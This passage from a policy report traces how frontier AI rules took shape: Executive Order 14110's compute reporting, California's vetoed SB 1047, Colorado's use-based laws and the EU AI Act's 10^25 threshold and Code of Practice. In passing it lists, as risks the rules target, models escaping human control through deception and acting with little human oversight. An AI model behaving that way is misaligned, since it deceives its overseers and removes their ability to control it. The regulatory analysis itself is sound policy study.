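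Under Anthropic's June 2026 framework, the government could intervene only if a model failed its tests. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* is more specific about which companies it covers. It would apply to developers that have both trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI expects the compute figure to become less reliable and wants the regulator to eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities.

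None of the offers in the table relied on a fixed amount of training compute. Altman had mentioned compute only as a second choice, and company staff had helped write the paper that suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations, but governments turned such a number into a legal trigger. The companies' cooperation therefore does more to explain why governments examined models than why they used operation counts to select them.

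Governments' dependence on developers explains the focus on individual models better than the companies' lobbying does. Developers disagreed about whether the law should cover models or uses, and the largest ones opposed several of the strictest proposals for models. Governments still built on the tests that developers already ran before each release, partly because they had few other sources of information. The companies' preference for light regulation is more visible in what the early arrangements left out. Above all, the institutes that tested the models had no power to stop a release.

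## United States, 2023 to 2024: licensing proposals, an executive order and a vetoed bill

Two senators soon took up Altman's idea of a licensing agency. On September 8, 2023, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who led the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, published a framework for an AI act that would have required some developers to hold a license. Over the following year, President Biden and the legislatures of California and Colorado each produced a text with a different trigger for its requirements.

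| Text | Trigger | Addressee | Main duties | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework, September 2023 | A sophisticated general-purpose model, or a model for high-risk situations | The developing company | Hold a license; test before release; report incidents | Action by an oversight body; private lawsuits |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | A model above 10^26 operations (10^23 for biological data), or a very large computing cluster | The developer or the cluster's owner | Report to the Commerce Department | Civil or criminal penalties |
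| Colorado SB 24-205, May 2024 | A high-risk AI system | Developers and business users | Take care to avoid discrimination; assess impacts yearly | Action by the state attorney general |
| California SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | A model above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million | The developer | Write and follow a safety protocol; test; hire auditors | Up to 10 percent of the model's computing cost, then 30 percent |

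### A license for GPT-4 and for facial recognition

The framework, a short outline from the Office of Senator Blumenthal, combined a model trigger with a use trigger. A company would have had to register with a new, independent oversight body if it developed a "sophisticated" general-purpose model such as GPT-4 or a model for a high-risk situation such as facial recognition. A face-matching program that cost a few thousand dollars to train could therefore have needed a license, as GPT-4 would have. Licensed companies would have had to manage risks, test models before release, control the quality of their data and report harmful incidents. The oversight body would have had the power to audit applicants, and people harmed by an AI system would have been able to sue.

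Blumenthal hoped to have a "detailed legislative proposal" ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The senators apparently never turned the licensing plan into a bill. *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*, a press release from Senator Hawley's office during the next Congress, still calls it a framework.

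It is less clear why they stopped there. The outline didn't define "sophisticated" or set a standard that models had to meet, which were the hardest parts to draft. It also combined licensing with other disputes, including export controls, children's use of AI, and whether AI companies should lose the protection of Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Each of these probably added opponents. More generally, *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* observes that a statute can be blocked at more points than an agency rule can.

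In September 2025 the same senators introduced a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, developers of advanced AI would have to submit their systems before deployment for tests of whether people could use them as weapons or lose control of them. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) adds that the results would help the energy secretary design a permanent evaluation system.

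### What the executive order asked for

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), on October 30, 2023, seven weeks after the senators published their framework. The order did not need a vote in Congress. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models".

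The order defined these models partly by what they could do. A model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters and perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

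No company could reliably apply that definition before training. *Frontier AI Regulation* had run into the same problem three months earlier. So until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the order required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Bullock and colleagues note that, for general-purpose models, this number was the only test of whether companies had to report.

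For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the general threshold and about a third of what GPT-3 took. The order therefore did not treat compute as an equally good guide to danger in every field.

Companies above either threshold had to report on three subjects:

- their training plans, and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers
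- who held the model's weights, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software flaws, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Section 4.2 of the executive order gave the government no power to block the release of a model that did badly in testing.

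The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The rule applied to connected machines in one data center with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to about 320,000 A100 chips. Working at 40 percent of its maximum, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold for models, in 29 days. A cluster a third of the size would take about three months, so a company could have trained a reportable model on a cluster it did not have to report.

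### An information power from 1950

The legal basis for these reports was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president prepare American industry to support the national defense. It also lets the president demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony from "any person" as needed to administer the act, including to study whether industry can meet defense needs.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, explained in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) why safety tests on AI models were a matter of defense production. The bureau reasoned that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and surveillance equipment already used AI and would need the most capable models to stay competitive. It concluded that the government had to know how many companies were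 building such models, whether the models worked reliably and whether an enemy could disable them. The government also had to prepare the defense industry for adversaries who might use the models to develop weapons.

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, called this an overreach. It argued that earlier presidents had used the act for tangible shortages and production crises, and that the act's definition of national defense was too narrow to support parts of the order. The broad wording of the information power helps the government's case, but the power is meant to support the rest of the act. If the government can use it for any technology that weapons makers might someday buy, it can demand information from all but a few industries.

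The act shaped the reporting duty because its information power lets the government collect reports but not license models or require that they be safe. A president relying on that power could ask companies for their test results but do little in response. The act probably also influenced which risks companies had to report on, since biological weapons and cyberattacks fit a defense statute more easily than biased hiring software does. The order dealt with civil rights and labor through instructions to federal agencies.

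There is less reason to think the act determined that the model would be the unit. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that most of its surveys under the act ask about employment, suppliers, finances and research spending, which are facts about companies. A trigger based on a company's research budget would have suited that practice at least as well as one based on a model.

The order relied on a different law for foreign customers, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which applies to national emergencies that come from abroad. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreigner who used their machines to train a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The temporary threshold was again 10^26 operations, but the training also had to take place on a cluster above the 10^20 limit. Because the same unit appeared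 under both laws, the Defense Production Act probably did not dictate the choice. The drafters more likely settled on large training runs first and then looked for legal powers that covered them.

### The reporting rule that never took effect

On January 26, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed a permanent rule. Every quarter, a company would have to report any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned to start within six months. The bureau would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. After reporting once, a company would have to confirm each quarter that it had nothing new to report, until it had done so for seven quarters in a row.

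The proposal kept the temporary threshold for general-purpose models and left biological models to a separate survey. It clarified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. It also redefined a cluster, requiring faster connections between machines but no longer requiring them all to be in one data center.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters. It expected all new respondents together to spend 5,000 hours a year complying, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. That is a trivial expense for a company spending $100 million on a training run. A company that ignored the rule would have risked civil and criminal penalties, according to the law firm Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*.

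The bureau had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies the revoking order as Executive Order 14148. Biden had been able to act quickly because his order did not need Congress's approval, but this also made it easier to revoke than a statute.

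### SB 1047's covered models

California's legislature could write new law, so it did not have to fit its rules to a defense statute, but it still chose nearly the same trigger as the executive order. State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which both houses passed in late August 2024, even defined a computing cluster in almost the same words. This is further evidence that the Defense Production Act did not determine the unit of regulation, although California partly copied the order, so its choice was not independent.

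The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, at a cost of more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Bullock and colleagues thought the cost condition made no difference at first, because a training run of that size already cost more than $100 million. But Heim and Koessler estimated that such a run cost only $70 million, in which case the condition would have excluded some models from the start. It would also have excluded larger models as computation became cheaper. If prices kept falling at their recent rate, within about seven years the bill would have covered only models trained with about 10^27 operations or more.

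The bill also applied to companies that fine-tuned someone else's covered model, meaning that they trained the finished model further on additional data. If the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, the result was a new covered model and the company became its developer. With less computation, the new version could count as a "derivative" of the original. The original developer had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not pose unreasonable risks, even if it no longer controlled them, which worried companies that released their weights openly. The definition of a fine-tuned derivative was also awkwardly drafted. It can be read to cover only fine-tuning that cost more than $10 million, although removing a model's safeguards usually costs far less.

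The rule also did not clearly close the loophole that *Frontier AI Regulation* had described. A company that took a published model from just below the threshold to just above it would not be fine-tuning a covered model, because the original model was not covered.

### Protocols, critical harms and penalties

Under the vetoed bill, before starting to train a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down fully, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to cover how the developer would test the model, when it would shut the model down, and how it would handle later modifications. The developer had to follow the protocol, publish a redacted copy, and show the full version to the state attorney general on request. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm" and keep records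 detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year.

A critical harm was one of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
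- harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a developer would not have been liable for a chatbot that repeated a chemistry textbook.

The bill would not have required developers to get permission to train or release a model, as a licensing system would. But it would have prohibited them from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which went well beyond the executive order's reporting duty. The developer would have first judged whether the risk was unreasonable, and the attorney general could have challenged that judgment in court.

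SB 1047 based even the size of its main civil penalty for developers on the individual model. The maximum was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum would be $10 million and then $30 million. The EU AI Act instead bases its maximum fine on the company's worldwide turnover, so a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue could owe $1.5 billion. SB 1047's penalty applied only if a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Under the bill, courts could also award damages and order a company to stop, which may have been the greater threat.

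### How amendments changed the bill

The version the state senate passed in May 2024 had no cost condition. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough compute that its developer could expect it to perform as well as a 10^26-operation model from 2024. As algorithms improved, that second condition would have covered models trained with less and less compute. The final bill replaced it with the $100 million minimum. Bullock and colleagues point out that this reversed how the bill's coverage would change over time. The bill went from guarding against missing capable models that were cheap to train to guarding against burdening developers whose large models had become cheap.

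The earlier bill would also have created a Frontier Model Division inside the state's technology department. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the division would have reviewed developers' yearly certifications, issued safety standards and advised the attorney general on violations. An earlier draft would have expanded the crime of perjury so that people who signed false statements could be prosecuted. The final bill dropped both provisions but kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with the power to approve yearly updates to the compute thresholds from 2027.

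Some amendments made the bill stricter. A committee of the California State Assembly proposed removing the "limited duty exemption", which would have let developers avoid most duties for models they judged to lack hazardous capabilities. It also proposed requiring outside audits from 2028, which the final text changed to 2026. But overall, the amendments replaced a specialized regulator with duties that the attorney general would enforce, mostly after something had gone wrong.

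### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe and might have to act without Congress, but his main objections concerned the unit of regulation. Newsom (2024) wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether an AI system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

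These objections call for opposite remedies, and Newsom did not choose between them. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, a law should cover more models, including those from the startups that the bill deliberately left out. If the danger depends on the setting in which a model is used, a law should regulate uses instead of models, as the EU's 2021 draft did.

Newsom's point about specialized models was good. The executive order had a lower threshold for biological data and SB 1047 did not, so a model trained on DNA sequences with 10^24 operations would have come under the order but not the bill. His remark about basic functions is less convincing, because one customer can use a general-purpose model to summarize emails while another uses it to look for software flaws. Newsom also called for a law that could adapt to the technology. The bill allowed yearly updates to its compute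 thresholds, but apart from inflation adjustments, only the legislature could have changed the $100 million minimum.

West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reported that Wiener had defended the cost conditions on the grounds that they exempted most smaller startups, and had argued that California should lead because Congress was slow to regulate technology. He called the veto a setback for everyone who believed that AI developers needed oversight, according to Courthouse News.

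The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave a more detailed reply in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. He argued that if companies develop dangerous systems without precautions, rules on their use will come too late, because nobody can enforce such rules on every user, let alone on the systems themselves. This is a blunter version of the deployment safety problem from *Frontier AI Regulation*. The argument is convincing for models that could help kill thousands of people, but much less so for a bank's lending software, because a regulator can find the bank and inspect its decisions.

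Newsom wrote in his veto message that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days. He also asked a group of academics, including the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, to study the risks of leading models. A year later he signed SB 53, a different law on frontier developers.

### Colorado's law on decisions

Colorado had taken the other approach in SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, four months before the veto. The law applied to "high-risk" AI systems whatever their size. Developers and the businesses that used their systems had to assess the systems' impact every year and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law would have covered a small program that ranked job applicants, but not a frontier model that nobody used for important decisions about people.

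Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that legislators postponed the start of the Colorado law from February to June 30, 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law, although Musk had supported SB 1047. On April 27, 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). On May 14 Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The senate majority leader, Robert Rodriguez, called the 2024 law "pretty aggressive" and said he had perhaps been ahead of his time, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). The original law never took effect, so Biden's order is the only one of the four texts that ever imposed requirements on companies.

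Colorado's replacement law is narrower but still regulates uses. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) defines the covered technology as technology that processes personal data and generates outputs such as scores, rankings or recommendations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that duties begin when such a tool "materially influences" a consequential decision about a consumer. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that the law drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments, keeps disclosure and record-keeping requirements, and allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

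Colorado's law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. The state's attorney general published interim draft rules in October 2026 and promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted a firmer guarantee and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). California's use-based rules for automated decisions, under the state's privacy law, start on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, expects January to mark the real start of compliance for such technology.

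## European Union, 2021 to 2026: how a law about uses gained rules for models

The EU's AI Act contains rules for both uses of AI and models. The Commission's 2021 draft covered only uses and practices. Later drafts from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, show that the rules for models began as a way to fix the rules for uses.

### The value chain

In its 2021 draft, the Commission put most duties on the company that sold the finished AI system. It asked suppliers of pre-trained models only to cooperate "as appropriate" (Kutterer, 2024, *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*). The Commission assumed that companies building high-risk systems would get the information they needed from their suppliers, which was reasonable when most models did one narrow task, such as sorting images.

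It was less reasonable for a firm that builds a hiring tool on a large language model it rents from another company. The firm can test the rankings, rewrite the model's instructions and have a person check the results. But it cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model, so it may be unable to fix a model that marks down applicants with foreign names. Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act foundation models from gridlock to go ahead* makes this argument on behalf of small companies in the value chain, the series of companies between the training of a model and the person who uses the product.

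Governments first used the value chain to argue for exempting general-purpose systems. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then held the presidency of the Council of the EU, noted in a progress report that the provider of such a system may have little or no influence over whether a product built on it obeys the law. That month's exemption followed this reasoning and made whoever gave a system its purpose responsible. In the same report, several governments suggested reconsidering who should carry the duties.

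Customers use a model without knowing how it was made, and its provider doesn't know how they will use it.

In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release, the French presidency's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil établissant des règles* (Council of the EU, 2022) reversed the exemption. If customers might use a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose, its provider would have to meet the high-risk requirements on risk management, data, documentation, accuracy and security. It would also have to give those customers the information they needed to comply. The text left out the human oversight requirement, probably because oversight depends on how a customer sets up the product.

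General-purpose systems had no "intended purpose", so the French text defined theirs as any possible high-risk use. A provider could avoid this by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, but only if it did so in good faith and had no good reason to expect misuse. Small and medium-sized companies were exempt.

The member states agreed on a common position on December 6, 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. According to SCL's *Council of the EU adopts position on Artificial Intelligence Act*, some high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems, but the Commission would specify how in a later act, after a consultation and an impact assessment. Kutterer thinks postponing the details avoided a clash between governments that increasingly disagreed.

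European governments first turned to the companies behind general-purpose AI because of a gap in their own draft law, not because of ChatGPT. They were still regulating uses, though, since the duties depended on whether a customer might put the AI to a high-risk use.

### Parliament's foundation models

The European Parliament had moved more slowly than the Council, so it could take ChatGPT into account. It adopted its position on June 14, 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk* notes that a new Article 28b introduced the term "foundation model" into the legal text. The article's duties applied to these models regardless of the risk category of their uses.

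Providers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They would have had to involve independent experts and document any risks they could not remove. Providers of generative models would also have had to disclose that content came from AI, design their models to avoid illegal content, and summarize the copyrighted material in their training data. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) stresses that Article 28b covered only the providers of foundation models. Companies that used the models came under the Act's other rules.

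Parliament set no compute threshold. A startup with a modest foundation model would have had the same duties as OpenAI.

### Who proposed two tiers

The Commission verbally introduced the idea of tiers in the negotiations on October 2 and 3, 2023. Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023) relays a report by the news service Contexte. According to Contexte's sources, all foundation models would have to follow basic good practices, and those with significant impact would have extra duties, such as outside audits. One source said the threshold was "not yet clear", and another said size might be a criterion. Stanford CRFM (2023), a research center on foundation models, also attributed the two-tier proposal to the Commission.

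The Commission may not have originated the idea. Open Future, a nonprofit, said the Commission's proposal resembled its own from July. The think tank Bruegel made a similar case in *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, citing the EU's rules for very large online platforms as a template. It argued that the developers of "systemic" models tend to be large enough to afford compliance, and that a small firm with few customers can do less damage. These arguments support criteria based on a company's size and a model's reach, which don't require measuring what the model can do.

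That month Google (2023) asked negotiators to reject a tier for "general purpose systems at scale", which it thought would overlap with the rest of the Act. It wanted binding rules only for systems in high-risk applications, along with a code of practice for the most advanced models. Google also called compute, training data and user numbers unsuitable as thresholds.

A deal on tiers seemed close after a negotiating session on October 24, but in November France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against it. They supported "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. Under their proposal, developers would publish a data sheet on each model, including results from bias studies. Their central objection, quoted in Verdict, was that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology". Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France,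 Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules* reports that the three governments also wanted to give companies some leeway on sanctions. France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, which built such models, had pressed for lighter rules.

The three governments were right that the original draft regulated applications, but their paper did not answer the value-chain argument. The maker of a hiring tool could learn from a data sheet that a model is biased, but the data sheet would not oblige anyone to fix it.

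### From 10^26 to 10^25

The Commission circulated a written compromise on November 19, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act update* (2023). The compromise separated general-purpose AI models from the systems built on them. The Spanish presidency included a version of the text in a note it sent to governments through the Council of the EU on November 28. The leaked *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), apparently from December 6, shows what changed in the final week.

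| Provision | November 28 draft | December 6 draft | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute that creates a presumption | More than 10^26 | More than 10^25 | More than 10^25 |
| At least 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Creates a presumption of significant market impact, enough for the higher tier | No longer puts a model in the higher tier | A factor the Commission considers when designating a model |
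| Duty to evaluate the model | All general-purpose models | Models with systemic risk | Models with systemic risk |
| Openly released models | Exemption still under discussion | Exempt from documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk | Exempt from documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk |

Negotiators reached a political agreement on December 8. Kutterer reports that they had considered thresholds from 10^21 operations, less than a hundredth of the computation used to train GPT-3, to 10^26, more than any existing model had used. The November draft set the threshold at 10^26, the same figure as in President Biden's executive order, issued four weeks earlier, and in the example in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Neither draft gives a reason for its number, and no public document appears to explain why negotiators lowered the November figure by a factor of ten.

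The two drafts do suggest a possible reason. In the November draft, the test of 10,000 business users could still have put popular models in the higher tier. Once the drafters removed that test, a threshold of 10^26 would have left the tier empty unless the Commission added models itself. Heim and Koessler found that even by July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26. With a threshold of 10^25, the tier probably included GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra from the start.

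The user test also fit the value-chain argument better. If the concern is that thousands of firms depend on a model they cannot repair, counting those firms measures it more directly than training compute does. The value chain explains why EU law came to cover model providers, but the choice of 10^25 operations owes more to the advantages of compute as a measure. The Act's own explanation, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, is that training takes so much planning that a provider can know in advance whether its model will cross the threshold.

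### How a model enters the higher tier

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after a model crosses the threshold, or after learning that it will. With the notification, the provider can argue that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the evidence insufficient, the model stays in the systemic-risk tier. The argument has to be about the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general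 purpose AI models* (2025). Kutterer suspects that lawmakers included the right to argue for an exception because so little was known about the risks of such models.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the types of input and output, results on capability tests, and the model's reach. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high market impact, and the Commission must also consider the number of registered end users. The Commission could therefore designate a model trained with 10^24 operations that half of Europe's banks relied on, but the designation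 would not be automatic.

Heim and Koessler find it unclear what an "equivalent" impact means, since the first condition in Article 51 mentions only capabilities. The word "impact" is probably left over from the November draft, which had reach as a separate condition and referred to "capabilities or impact" equivalent to either condition. The drafters later deleted the condition on reach.

The Commission must also amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the Act gives conflicting guidance on whether to raise or lower it. Article 51 mentions better algorithms, which would justify a lower number. The definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models, and Heim and Koessler read this as a group that changes over time, which implies that the number should rise as the leading models grow. The threshold was still 10^25 in the version of the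 Act consolidated on July 27, 2026, after lawmakers had amended other parts.

### What providers must do

Article 53 applies to all general-purpose models, though openly released ones are exempt from the documentation duties. Providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities and tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content.

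This deals with only half of the value-chain problem. The maker of the hiring tool gets information about the model, but Article 53 does not oblige the provider to fix a biased model. The 2022 French draft would have gone further by applying the high-risk requirements on data and accuracy to the provider. Kutterer objects instead that the new transparency rules do not help a company that builds on a narrow model, even though such a company can also inherit biased data.

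Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must test the models, reduce risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the models and the hardware they run on. Testing must include attacking the model to find weaknesses. Heim and Koessler think the Act leaves room for a provider to drop precautions that its evaluations show are unnecessary.

### Society as a whole, one model at a time

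The Act's definition of systemic risk is broad in some ways. It covers actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights, public security or "the society as a whole", if the harm can spread widely along the value chain. The recital in the December draft mentions harm to democratic processes, discrimination, disinformation, and a chain reaction that could affect an entire city. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives discrimination and disinformation "at scale" as examples, along with weapons development and loss of control over autonomous models.

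But the risk must also be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and each provider assesses only its own models. Suppose five companies' chatbots each make local news sites slightly less profitable, and many of the sites close. Each provider could truthfully report that its model had made little difference, and Article 55 does not require anyone to add up the effects.

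Kutterer points out that systemic risk in finance mostly means ripple effects that can reach a whole ecosystem. The AI Act borrowed the term but tied it to the abilities of individual models. Kutterer calls the Act's definitions circular because they define high-impact capabilities, the risks specific to those capabilities, and systemic risk in terms of one another. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 listed bias, privacy and disinformation among the model's risks, but most of the listed risks had already appeared in smaller models. A provider could argue that such risks are not specific to the most advanced models, and so are not systemic however far they spread.

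### When a modified model counts as new

The rules for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025. Under the Commission's guidelines, published that July, a company that modifies another's model normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Treating every modification as a new model would have made thousands of small firms into model providers.

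For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the modification would have to take more than 10^25. Few companies will come close, since the largest amount of fine-tuning that Heim and Koessler knew of, apart from a small robotics model, added about 14 percent to the original training compute. If the modifier does not know the original model's training compute, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

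The rule protects small firms, but compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the danger a model poses. Someone can remove a model's safeguards with very little compute, and doing so will not make them the provider of a new model.

### The Code of Practice

The duties in Article 55 are short and general, so the Act provides for a code of practice to fill in the details. France, Germany and Italy had failed to keep binding duties for models out of the law, but codes became the main way to carry out those duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies in some other way.

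Independent experts drafted the code, and a dispute arose over which risks it should cover. In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice president responsible for technology. They objected that the latest draft made it voluntary to assess many risks to fundamental rights and democracy. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) summarizes their complaint as "legislator's intent overturned".

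The final version, published on July 10, 2025, requires signatories with systemic-risk models to assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and society as a whole, but have more discretion over which to pursue. The four mandatory risks closely resemble the dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues proposed testing for in 2023. Developers already had tests for most of them, and each can at least be studied by examining one model. The code thus narrowed the Act's broad definition of systemic risk toward risks that model evaluations could measure.

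Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reports that two members of Parliament, Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, welcomed the code as a compromise and a "first level of protection" but worried about its implementation. It was not yet clear then whether the major developers would sign. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed by early August. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright.

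### Enforcement

The higher tier has grown quickly. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, that its developer had officially reported as above 10^25 operations, and a few others that researchers estimated to be above it. By the end of December 2024, around 20 models were above that threshold, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025).

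The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU, while national authorities supervise most AI systems. The Spanish presidency proposed this division in November 2023, when it described the office as the first body in the world with powers to enforce rules on such models. The division is awkward when one company makes both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. In April 2026 governments were still negotiating who should supervise these products (Council of the EU, 2026).

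For the first year that the rules on models applied, the Commission could not fine providers for breaking them. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to impose fines, demand documents, evaluate models itself, and order providers to restrict or withdraw them. This gives it more power than the British and American testing institutes had under their voluntary agreements. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced a fine under these rules. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

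## Harms with no clear addressee or legal tool

The EU's AI Act counts harm to "the society as a whole" as a systemic risk, but it requires each provider to examine only its own models. Lawmakers may have settled for this because regulators can fine a large model's developer or give it orders, while some harms involve so many companies and users that a law would have nobody in particular to bind. A decline in public trust, for example, has thousands of small causes.

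### Accidents, misuse and structure

The idea that AI could do serious harm without any culprit was in print well before ChatGPT. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that analysts were dividing the risks into misuse and accidents, and missing others. Misuse means somebody uses AI for a bad purpose, such as making fake videos to disrupt politics. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In both cases, one person or system is the last step before the harm, and correcting that person or system would make the harm much less likely.

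Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a structural perspective, which considers how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. One of their examples is the European railroads of 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced governments to decide quickly whether to mobilize fully or not at all. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, yet some scholars think the timetables helped turn a crisis into a world war. Scholars still dispute how much the railroads mattered.

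Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main AI example concerns nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to retaliate after an attack. If AI made hidden missiles and submarines easier to find, a state might fear losing that ability and escalate early in a crisis. The resulting war might not involve any AI weapons. They thought it remained to be seen how plausible this scenario was.

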